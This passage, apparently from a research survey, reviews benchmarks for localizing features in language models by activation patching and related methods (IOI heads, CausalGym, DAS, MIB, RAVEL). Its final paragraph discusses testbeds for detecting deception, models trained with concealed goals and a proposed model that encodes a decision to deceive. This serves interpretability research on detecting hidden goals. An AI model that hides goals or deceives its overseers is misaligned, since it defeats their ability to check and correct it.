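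For trained language models, the nearest equivalent is a mechanism that researchers have already analysed by hand. Zhang and Nanda took 13 attention heads from the main groups in one such analysis, of the task with Mary and John, and checked how many they could find again by patching one head at a time. They found six to eight, depending on the corruption method and on whether they scored probability or logit difference. They always missed at least two of the three heads that copy the right name into the answer. The original analysis also relied partly on patching, so even full agreement would not have been independent confirmation.

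Other benchmarks specify the variable but not its location. CausalGym, for instance, has 29 tasks, such as testing whether an intervention can change the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. DAS scored highest, typically two to three times as high as patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that DAS leads because of its training objective, not because it finds a better location. They also found that the published code had swapped two sets of token positions, which affected 19 tasks. After they corrected the error, mean differences and probes scored nearly as high on those tasks as patching the whole state, while methods based on high-variance directions or clusters mostly still scored low.

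The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) and RAVEL mostly count how often an intervention produces the answer that a specified causal model predicts. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that this count can't reveal an inflated effect once patching the whole state gets every example right. RAVEL also requires an intervention to leave other attributes unchanged, such as a city's country when the target is its language. Patching the whole state fails this test completely because it replaces everything. Unlike effect size, the test therefore rewards a method for isolating one attribute.

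The tasks described here involve names, grammar and facts about places. The closest equivalents for deception are Jayabahu's game with a secret bit and the models that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested for concealed goals. In both, the researchers know what the model has been told or trained to hide, so they can check whether a probe reads it correctly. But they don't know which layer or direction the model uses, so neither setup can test a localization method. Such a test would need a model trained to carry its decision to deceive in a direction chosen in advance, with other directions that correlate with the decision but don't affect the answer.
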